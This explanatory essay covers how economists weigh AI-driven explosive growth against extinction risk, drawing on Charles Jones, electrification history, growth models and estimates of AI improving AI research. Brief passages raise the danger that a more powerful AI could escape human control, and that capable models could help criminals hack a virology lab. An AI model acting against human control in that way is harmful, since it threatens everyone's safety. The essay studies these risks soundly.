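# Whether AI Could Matter More Than Electricity: How Economists Assess Explosive Growth and Human Extinction

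## The claims and the terms in which economists compare them

Over the past decade, economists have modeled how artificial intelligence (AI) might change economic growth, and a few have included the possibility that it kills everyone. Charles Jones, who studies long-run growth at Stanford University, considered both in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He wrote that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that it may pose greater risks than nuclear weapons do. He was firmer about the benefits in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

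In the 2023 paper he claimed only that both outcomes are possible, but he also thought them correlated. AI seems most likely to endanger people if it becomes powerful enough to transform living standards. Someone who expects AI to have only modest effects can therefore reject both claims, but expecting enormous gains while dismissing the danger requires a further argument, for instance that very capable systems will be easy to control.

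In a May 2023 talk, Jones named two differences between AI and nuclear weapons, according to notes by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series. AI has enormous potential benefits alongside the risk of extinction, and its spread is harder to control. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones described two dangers. The first is that people with bad intentions might use a capable model to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. He thinks nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare, and AI models may not stay rare. The second danger is the AI itself, which he likens to a spaceship sighted near Pluto on its way to Earth. He repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people would keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are.

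### What different growth rates would mean

Most of the argument about benefits concerns growth rates, and small differences in these rates lead to large differences in income over a working life. If income grows at a steady yearly rate g, after T years it equals the starting income times (1 + g)^T, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | After 25 years | After 40 years |
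|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11-fold | 45-fold |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700-fold | about 36,000-fold |

The 2% row roughly matches US experience. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that US income per person doubled over the past 40 years. At 10% growth, income would rise about 50-fold over the same span. Jones gets a factor of 55 because he compounds growth continuously (e^(0.1 × 40) ≈ 55), while the table has 45 because it compounds once a year.

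For scale, Jones notes that Americans today are around 50 times richer than people in the least developed countries, and about 18 times richer than Americans were in 1870. At 10% annual growth, an economy would grow 18-fold in about 30 years, and at 30% in about 11. No country has come close to sustaining such rates. Vox, in an article on the idea of a growth explosion, considers the obvious candidates (England in the Industrial Revolution, Japan in the 1960s, China in recent decades) and finds that none sustained growth of 20 to 30% a year.

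### What the terms mean

"Living standards" in this literature usually means GDP per capita, the value of everything a country produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. Because it is an average, it could rise sharply while most people's incomes stayed the same. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that GDP also misses free digital services and quality improvements in personalised services, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The omission of health may be larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, raises the possibility that AI-based research gives people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than any change in growth.

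GDP per person rises over the long run mainly because productivity rises. Productivity is output per hour of work or, in a broader measure called total factor productivity, output per combined unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software).

How long a new technology keeps productivity growing depends on what kind of technology it is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, use the light bulb as an example of a single innovation, whose effect on growth fades once everyone who wants light bulbs has them. The electric dynamo did more because it made further inventions possible. Economists call this a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts other inventions. Baily and colleagues distinguish such technologies from inventions that improve the process of inventing, and they think generative AI, which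 produces text and images, is both.

Transformative AI is a stronger notion. It means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at lower cost than people, and it does not yet exist. Definitions differ in their details. One description that Agrawal and colleagues use comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. This description leaves out physical work, for which Jones adds advanced robots.

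If such systems arrived, growth might become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the term for growth ten times as fast as is typical of today's frontier economies. Total output in those economies grows by 2 or 3% a year, so explosive growth means roughly 20 to 30%. (Total output grows a little faster than output per person wherever the population is rising, a gap that matters at 2% and hardly at all at 30%.)

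An economic singularity is more extreme than explosive growth, because output in the growth model becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose each doubling of an economy takes half as long as the one before, with the first taking 35 years, the second 17.5 and the third 8.75. These intervals add up to 70 years, so the economy would double infinitely many times within that period. No real economy could do that, and such a model is most sensibly read as describing growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. Steady growth of 25% a year is explosive but never produces a singularity. "Technological singularity" is a different and looser idea, in which AI overtakes human intelligence and rapid, unpredictable change follows.

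Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Most economists who model it call it "existential risk", a phrase that other authors also use for disasters some people would survive. Yearly and total figures can differ greatly because risk accumulates over time, much as growth compounds. A 1% risk every year leaves about a 67% chance of surviving 40 years (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67), so the total risk is about one in three.

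### Four questions that need different evidence

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, complain that public discussions merge the question of how capable AI will become with those of what its capabilities would do to the economy and how governments should respond. Jones's pairing also brings in danger. Apart from the question of government response, that makes four questions: what AI will be able to do, how its capabilities become output, how dangerous it is, and how to weigh the gains against the dangers.

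Economists mostly rely on other researchers to assess what AI can do and will be able to do. Computer scientists build tests that track what AI systems can do, and other researchers collect forecasts of what they will do next. When the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held a conference on transformative AI in September 2025, the organisers asked participants to assume the technology exists and work out what follows for their own fields. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that a paper on the consequences of transformative AI is not evidence that transformative AI is coming.

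Economics studies how AI's abilities turn into output, and much of the disagreement is about this question. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked respondents how likely each scenario was and how the economy would perform under it. This let them measure how much people disagree about the economy when they assume the same AI capabilities, and experts disagreed a great deal. Experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about how quickly AI will improve. If that is right, even perfect knowledge of the next decade's AI models would leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

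Economists have the least to offer on how dangerous AI is. Nobody has data on the frequency of human extinction, and whether people can keep control of a system cleverer than themselves is a technical question on which AI researchers themselves disagree. Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his simplest model and says the values are "completely made up". In a later model in the same paper, he instead calculates how large a risk would be worth taking, which requires no estimate of the actual one. Economists do know something about incentives, though. Jones notes in his 2026 slides that companies racing to build AI do not bear the risk they impose on everyone else. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists safety risks and economic growth as separate items among nine challenges for economists.

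To weigh AI's gains against its dangers, economists can draw on long practice in comparing money with small risks of death. They can calculate what follows from a given growth rate, risk and set of preferences, but their data cannot settle how much people not yet born should count or whose appetite for risk should guide the decision. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI may accept gambles that the average person would refuse. He also cautioned that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

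Treating an AI's exam scores as proof of a coming boom skips the step from ability to output. Inferring modest danger from modest growth is just as wrong. Jones argues in his 2026 essay that tasks which still need people will delay the large gains, but that an AI superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab before those gains arrive. This weakens the correlation he described in 2023, at least in timing. Hacking a virology lab is closer to a threat of human extinction than hacking a bank, which is very far from one.

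### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart that compares several of these possibilities by US GDP per person. The chart, from Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plots the years 1870 to 2024 and continues to 2050 along four lines. One extends the historical growth trend of about 1.9% a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. The other two show a technological singularity, in a benign version that ends scarcity and a malign one that ends in human extinction. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, the benign line shoots straight up and the extinction line collapses to zero.

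Thornhill remarked in *Who's right about AI* that central banks rarely chart human extinction. The chart circulated widely and drew criticism. Richey objected in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines are not based on any model, regression or even spreadsheet. His objection is fair, although Wynne and Derr themselves call both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for giving either much weight. The chart is best read as a picture of the outcomes people are debating, and it gives no information on how likely each one is.

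Even as an illustration, the chart has two flaws. First, GDP per person after extinction would be undefined rather than zero, because there would be no people to divide output by. More importantly, a fall in income doesn't measure what people would lose, so economists who model extinction have to put a value on being alive. Second, the chart shows the boom and extinction as alternatives, whereas Jones has in mind a single path on which income climbs steeply and each year carries some chance of extinction.

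The two less extreme lines are close together. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves income about 3% above trend. Wynne and Derr estimate that gain at a few thousand dollars per person in 2050 and call it "not trivial but not earth shattering either". They took the 0.3 figure from the low end of a range estimated by Goldman Sachs economists. The median of that range, 1.5 points, would leave income about 16% above trend.

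The chart's trend line may be its most awkward feature for anyone who expects AI to outdo electricity. The trend has held at about 1.9% a year through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of the internal combustion engine and the computer. It also held through electrification, and Wynne and Derr observe that people at the time thought electrification was at least as important as people now think AI is.

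## What electricity did to economic growth, and what would make AI matter more

US income has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year, which is striking given how much people invented in that time. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's summary of the inventions. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and city life. Antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed, with no apparent effect on the long-run growth rate. The computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Few people told of this in 1970 would have predicted only 2% growth for another half-century.

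Jones treats new ideas as the long-run source of growth. It is puzzling, then, that such different inventions, arriving at irregular intervals, did not change the growth rate.

### Two readings of the 2% record

One interpretation is that great inventions raise the level of income, while something else sets the long-run growth rate. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu, Besiroglu suggests that the number of people sets it. People produce ideas and ideas make everyone more productive, so in one common family of growth models the pace of progress depends on how fast the number of workers and researchers grows. Electricity and computers gave these people better tools but didn't increase their number, and growth continued as before.

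In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that the great inventions may be what kept growth from slowing down, a view he calls pessimistic but possible. Clancy uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to explain how this could work. Suppose that new technology requires people to complete a long list of research tasks, and that each task takes 1% more hours every year because the easier discoveries have already been made. This alone would slow growth, but suppose machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees researchers to work on the rest. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

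A chart of US income can't show which reading is right, because both fit the same straight line and nobody can observe a United States without electricity. But the two readings imply very different values for the inventions. If growth would otherwise have dropped to 1%, inventions that held it at 2% for 50 years left income about 64% higher than it would have been. So AI could be as valuable as electricity and still leave growth at 2%.

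### How factories electrified

Economists know in unusual detail how American factories electrified. Before electrification, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Every shaft turned all day even when few machines were in use, a breakdown could stop the entire factory, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even when the work called for a different layout.

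Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison began selling power. The following shares of the capacity that drove factory machinery are calculated from horsepower and productivity figures in a companion report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam, driving machines directly | Factory output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
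|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 41% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 18% | 322 |

Many of these motors ran on electricity that steam engines generated, so the shares describe how power reached the machines. Between 1909 and 1919 the share of electric motors more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Output per hour rose by 72% in the following decade.

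The reason is that manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could then stop one group without stopping the rest, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

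The large gain came when manufacturers put a separate motor on every machine, a system called unit drive. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and its direct savings were slight. Its advantage was that machines could stand anywhere, so manufacturers arranged them in the order of the work and ran overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports of 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and the first firms to convert may have been those with the most to gain.

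So engineers knew about the gains two decades before they became visible in national statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this delay to explain the disappointing productivity growth of the early computer age. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes passages in which David attributes the delay mainly to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Architects and electrical engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, industry by industry and place by place. Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity, and only 3% had electric light at the turn of the century.

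David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also cite the price of power, which fell substantially relative to other prices only after 1914–17, as utilities built large power stations and regional networks. An investment boom in the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories.

When the gains came, they were large and widespread. Total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright find that TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

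Electricity was probably not the only cause of the faster growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so firms had a strong reason to use labour better. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, draws on David and Wright's work to estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s, or about half of the acceleration. Manufacturing was roughly 30% of the economy, so this comes to about 0.7 points for the whole economy. Investment in electrical equipment and improvements in making it add another 0.3, for a total of about one point a year.

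One percentage point is half of the normal growth rate, so it is odd that the 1920s did not start a new trend in income. Productivity growth did speed up. The companion report to Devine's article puts TFP growth in the whole economy at 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919 and 2.1% from 1919 to 1957. Income per person probably didn't follow because growth before 1919 had relied more on accumulating capital. In manufacturing, capital input grew 12-fold between 1879 and 1919, while output grew only six-fold. After that, firms got more output from the capital they had and added to it far more slowly. Electricity may have changed the sources of US growth much more than its rate.

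### The productivity J-curve

Part of a delay like this can be measurement error. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model a general-purpose technology that pays off only after firms make further investments. Many of these are intangible, such as retraining staff or reorganising work, and national accounts measure them poorly.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them for a year to redesign the production line. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers are producing a valuable design. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 115 units on the new line, so measured productivity jumps by 28%. The statistics understate productivity in the first year because they exclude the design from output, and they overstate productivity growth afterwards because they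 exclude it from inputs. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, somewhat like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors apply the method to computer hardware and software, and find that US TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. This is a large correction to the level of productivity but a smaller one to its growth rate, since a gap that built up over 40 years would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year.

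The J-curve can also be used to excuse weak productivity figures for any technology. An invention that costs a lot to install and never pays off would produce the same initial dip, so weak figures are evidence of a coming boom only if something else shows that firms are making the investments. Most factories of 1905 were unproductive by later standards because nobody had rebuilt them yet, so measurement was not the main problem with electrification.

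### What "more significant than electricity" could mean

People who compare AI with electricity may mean their effects on the level of income, its growth rate, or human welfare more broadly. AI could matter more than electricity by one of these measures and less by another.

Crafts's estimates allow a rough comparison of income levels. He finds that before 1919 electricity added about half as much to yearly growth as the roughly 0.7 percentage points that information and communications technology added until the mid-1990s. At 0.35 points a year for 20 years and one point a year for ten, electricity would have raised income in 1929 by somewhat under 20%. A similar calculation for computers, software and communications equipment between 1974 and 2000 gives a little over 20%. If AI added 16% in a decade, as in the median Goldman Sachs estimate, it would nearly match electricity's first three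 decades, while the low-end estimate of 3% would be a much smaller gain. On this measure, AI could raise income more than electricity did through growth effects that economists would find believable.

The benchmark understates electricity's eventual effect, because electricity went on contributing to growth after 1929. But it can also overstate how much electricity added, because Crafts measures gross contributions, which don't subtract what the same money and effort would have achieved elsewhere. Subtracting this can reduce the estimated contribution of even a famous invention to almost nothing in its early years. Crafts cites an estimate that without James Watt's improved steam engine of 1769, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

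Raising the long-run growth rate is a much harder test, because apparently none of the great inventions since 1870 has done so. If AI permanently raised growth from 2% to 3%, income after 50 years would be about 63% higher than on the old trend, and the gap would keep widening. Jones calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" in his 2026 essay. The case for it has to rest on arguments about how AI works, since the past 150 years of US growth contain no example.

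Welfare is the broadest of the three measures and the hardest to compare. It is also the only one that properly counts the harm if AI kills people. AI-based research might add decades of healthy life, but these would barely show up in GDP per person, because someone who enjoys 20 more healthy years in retirement produces no more than before and may lower the average. However, electricity also brought benefits beyond output, and AI's largest health benefits are still only hoped for.

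In his slides, Jones suggests a simpler comparison, between how much the internet changed the world from 1990 to 2020 and how much AI will change it from 2015 to 2045. He expects AI to change it much more, and points out that a change can be very large even if it takes 30 years instead of five.

### Why AI might break the pattern

The main argument for treating AI differently from electricity is that AI may automate invention. The economist Mohamed El-Erian reports that James Manyika of Google draws this contrast and describes AI as increasingly an "invention machine for inventions".

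Besiroglu argues that if the number of workers and researchers sets the pace of growth, then AI that can do everything people do would add to that number. Human populations grow by a few percent a year at most, but companies can build computer chips as fast as they can pay for them. The new digital researchers would produce ideas that make the economy richer, and a richer economy could afford more chips. (The next section gives the equations.) Besiroglu also notes that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so it isn't fixed at 2%. He puts the chance of explosive growth lasting a decade or more at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy puts it at 10 to 20%.

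Clancy doubts that automating thought is new. Books replaced some face-to-face teaching, and machines replaced the people who once did calculations by hand. Jones also notes that several earlier general-purpose technologies automated part of research, for instance through better scientific instruments. Growth stayed at 2% throughout, so Clancy expects this pattern to continue unless automation becomes much faster or takes over every task.

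Besiroglu replies that earlier machines automated small pieces of production one at a time and required costly changes everywhere else, whereas AI with human abilities could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing ways of working. The history of electrification gives some reason to doubt this, because electric motors also fitted easily into old factories and achieved little while they were used that way.

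However, electricity and AI replace different things. Devine estimates that driving machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably closer to a twentieth, so a cheaper source of power could never save much by itself. Pay for human work makes up more than half of national income, so a cheap and full substitute for labour would save a great deal even in a firm that reorganised nothing. This supports Besiroglu's view, but only for AI that can do whole jobs. Where AI does only part of a job, it looks more like the motor in the basement, because the slower tasks left to people can limit the total gain.

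### Whether AI will spread like a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow the older pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on people changing their habits and organisations changing their structure. In fields such as medicine, it also depends on proof that a system is safe. They cite the redesign of factories for electricity as a precedent, and expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

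Their argument is strongest if AI is a tool that organisations must learn to use. It would be weaker for the systems Besiroglu has in mind, which could run companies and might do much of the reorganising themselves. The two sides disagree partly about whether such systems will exist and whether people would let them take on this work.

So far AI appears to be spreading faster than electricity did. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, the share would rise 20 percentage points in a little over three years, whereas electric motors took ten years to go from 5% to 25% of factory power. The comparison overstates AI's progress, because a firm can count as a user after adopting it for one minor purpose. El-Erian cites a Google study which found that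 AI's spread has been very broad but rather shallow. Most firms have not yet made AI a deep part of their work, and much of its potential to raise productivity remains unused.

Investment in AI is growing faster than its use. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. That is about 2.4% of US GDP, although some of the money is spent abroad or on things other than AI. El-Erian thinks the borrowing behind this boom has helped to push up interest rates, including those on mortgages, and that data centres have raised electricity prices in parts of the US. This spending shows that the companies expect enormous demand, but it is weaker evidence that their customers have begun to reorganise their work around AI, as manufacturers once rebuilt their factories around electricity.

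Most firms already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, which gives it a clear advantage over early electricity. But Britain adopted electricity quickly without gaining as much from it as the United States did. It built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, with American methods to copy, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright report that manufacturing TFP growth in Britain rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to only 1.9% in 1924–37, far below the American rate of the 1920s. They suspect that the United States gained more because its managers had more experience with high wages and its schools supplied more workers who could adapt to the new factories.

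Writing about computers in 1999, David and Wright thought the history of the dynamo justified patience with a technology that had not yet raised productivity. They warned against using that history to conclude that a surge in productivity must eventually come, or to predict when.

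## How automating research could make growth explode

Besiroglu's argument that AI could add to the number of researchers depends on ideas being usable by everyone at once, unlike a machine, which serves only a few workers at a time. A factory that doubles its workforce needs twice as many machines, but it can keep using the same product design. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in 1990 and later received a Nobel prize for it.

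A larger population can therefore make people richer on average. A country with twice as many workers and twice as many machines can produce twice as much using the ideas it already has. If the extra people also come up with new ideas, output more than doubles and income per person rises.

For most of history this worked as a feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas and better ideas fed more people. The economist Michael Kremer found that growth over the past million years was roughly proportional to the number of people alive, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, though economists dispute how reliable the figures for the distant past are. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries had fewer children and extra output stopped turning into extra people. Digital researchers of the kind Besiroglu describes would restore it.

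### The idea production function

Economists describe what research yields with an idea production function. A common form is:

growth of Q = q · R^λ · Q^(φ−1)

Q is the stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can divide up the work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ were 1, the last term would disappear and a fixed number of researchers could keep growth going forever. If φ is below 1, growth becomes harder to sustain as ideas accumulate.

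The evidence favours a value of φ well below 1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, research effort has to grow by 3% for every 1% growth in ideas. Steady growth of 2% a year then takes 6% more research effort every year, and once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers. These values fit the US record fairly well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors which implies that each extra 1% of research effort supports about 0.32% of extra productivity, close to the third of a percent in this example.

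This is why growth now depends on the number of researchers. Countries can raise that number for a while by moving workers from other jobs into research, but in the long run the supply of human researchers can't grow faster than the population.

### What changes when machines do the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and better ideas make it possible to run more of them. R then grows with Q^θ, where θ is the percentage by which research effort rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. Putting this into the equation gives:

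growth of Q = q · Q^(λθ + φ − 1)

Growth speeds up if λθ is greater than 1 − φ, which means research effort rises faster than research gets harder. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, θ has to exceed 3. The table shows the yearly growth of ideas in three cases that all start at 2%.

| θ | Start | After 25 years | After 40 years | After 45 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.33% | 1.11% | 1.05% | 1% |
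| 3 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | infinite |

At θ = 2 the economy adds the same amount of ideas every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. At θ = 4 the model reaches a singularity in year 50, but growth takes 25 years to rise from 2% to 4%, which would look like a healthy boom. Growth reaches 20% only five years before the singularity.

The number of years until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of the initial growth rate and the margin by which λθ exceeds 1 − φ. At θ = 3.1 the margin is only 0.1, and the same economy would take 500 years to get there.

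The margin matters less where progress is already fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so developers need a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability. At this starting rate, a margin of 0.1 would produce a singularity in about nine years. So AI software could take off while the rest of the economy barely speeds up.

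A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a test for it. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research inputs takes less time than the previous one, even though it is twice as large. If doubling the inputs exactly doubles the output, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

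Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, considers the simplest case, in which doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so θ = 1. The loop then accelerates only if λ is greater than 1 − φ. With the values for the whole US economy, λ would be 1 and 1 − φ would be 3, so growth would fade. An explosion would therefore require ideas for better AI software to become harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general, or other feedback loops, such as better chips and more money to buy them.

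Ord notes that this simple case includes the number of AI researchers a given stock of chips can run but leaves out any gains in their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody has a good equation for how additional intelligence affects research, so most of the models omit the most discussed part of an "intelligence explosion".

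### Machines that can build more machines

Growth could also explode through ordinary production, without new ideas. Today, investing in more machines raises output only so much because machines need workers. A farmer's first tractor is very useful, but the tenth mostly sits in the barn. If AI and robots could do the farmer's job, the farm could buy a robot driver with every tractor, and the tenth pair would be as useful as the first as long as there was land to plough.

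Aghion and his co-authors treat AI as the latest stage in a long process in which capital takes over tasks from labour. If capital takes over every task, everything needed for production except land and natural resources can grow through investment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this case and finds that automating production alone, so that machines can make copies of themselves, is enough to raise growth dramatically.

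In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, the price of enough chips to match the computation in a human brain. At that price, the economy would need to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have managed in the past and several East Asian countries have far exceeded. Delays of a few years in building the systems lower the predicted growth rate only a little.

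The result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to save 46% of its output. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, which is well within the uncertainty, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, without which an AI can't lay bricks or nurse patients, and assume software as efficient as the brain. However, they hold the price of computing constant, though it has fallen for decades, and further falls would lower the cost per worker.

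The two routes reinforce each other. Suppose a fully automated economy doubles its machines and its research effort. The machines double output, and by the estimate above the research raises productivity by about another 25%, so output grows to 2.5 times its original level. The economy can then pay for the next doubling sooner than it paid for the last. This would still be true, but just barely, if scarce land or minerals meant that doubling the machines raised output by only 60%.

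### How much automation it would take

Full automation may be far away, so it is important to know how much partial automation would do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine both routes in a model with several kinds of research, including AI software and computer hardware. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve the software and the next generation of chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

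If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, automating just 8% would double the long-run growth rate, and 13% would make growth explosive. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that these results depend on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research have diminished, and the share of tasks automated. Economists can estimate the first two from past data.

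The two thresholds are close together because feedback compounds, so an economy that has doubled its growth rate through feedback is already most of the way to an explosion. If every 1% rise in output eventually causes a further rise of 0.5%, which causes another of 0.25%, and so on, the total is 2%, twice the original rise. If each 1% causes a further 0.9%, the total is 10%, and if it causes a further 1%, the total has no limit.

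Hardware research is the most important kind of research to automate for explosive growth. In their column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. This is because chip designers have faced much weaker diminishing returns than other researchers. An AI that helped to design chips could be a bigger step than AI companies automating their own programming, though their plans to do that get most of the attention.

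Davidson and his co-authors call growth explosive if it keeps speeding up until output becomes infinite, a point known as a singularity. Growth of 20 or 30% a year is not enough to meet this definition. An economy just past the 13% threshold could go on for many decades before anything spectacular happened. In a separate simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. But full automation of software research is a very strong assumption, and the simulation leaves out tasks that might hold the economy back.

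The 13% figure also depends on the assumption that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case). In a simple economy of this kind with equally important tasks, doing 13% of them a thousand times as much raises output about 2.5-fold, even if nobody does any more of the remaining 87%. Doing that 13% a million times as much raises output six-fold, and doing still more of it can raise output without limit.

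Most workplaces don't operate like this. A restaurant that could wash its dishes a thousand times as often would not serve two and a half times as many meals. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out such bottlenecks, which they consider important. With bottlenecks, they say, AI-induced growth would trail off, as it does in work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. But they argue that growth could still explode if AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. So 13% is best read as the threshold for an economy with no essential human tasks, and the true threshold could be far higher.

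### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Cunningham is an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a September 2026 paper, he and eight co-authors, including Halperin, tried to measure the loop in which AI improves AI. They asked whether AI is now good enough at research to speed up its own progress without additional people or chips. The model with the 13% figure, which Halperin also worked on, instead describes what would follow from a given amount of automation.

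They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The loop has three steps:

1. Research makes AI algorithms more efficient. Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so the authors assume that three times the effort eventually yields three times the efficiency.
2. More efficient algorithms make more capable models. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
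3. More capable models make researchers more productive, by an amount that nobody has measured directly.

For the loop to keep itself going, the seven points have to roughly triple research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so adopting the newer model would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

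Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at around 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Engineers surveyed at the company thought Claude had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would less than double research effort, and each turn of the loop would be weaker than the last.

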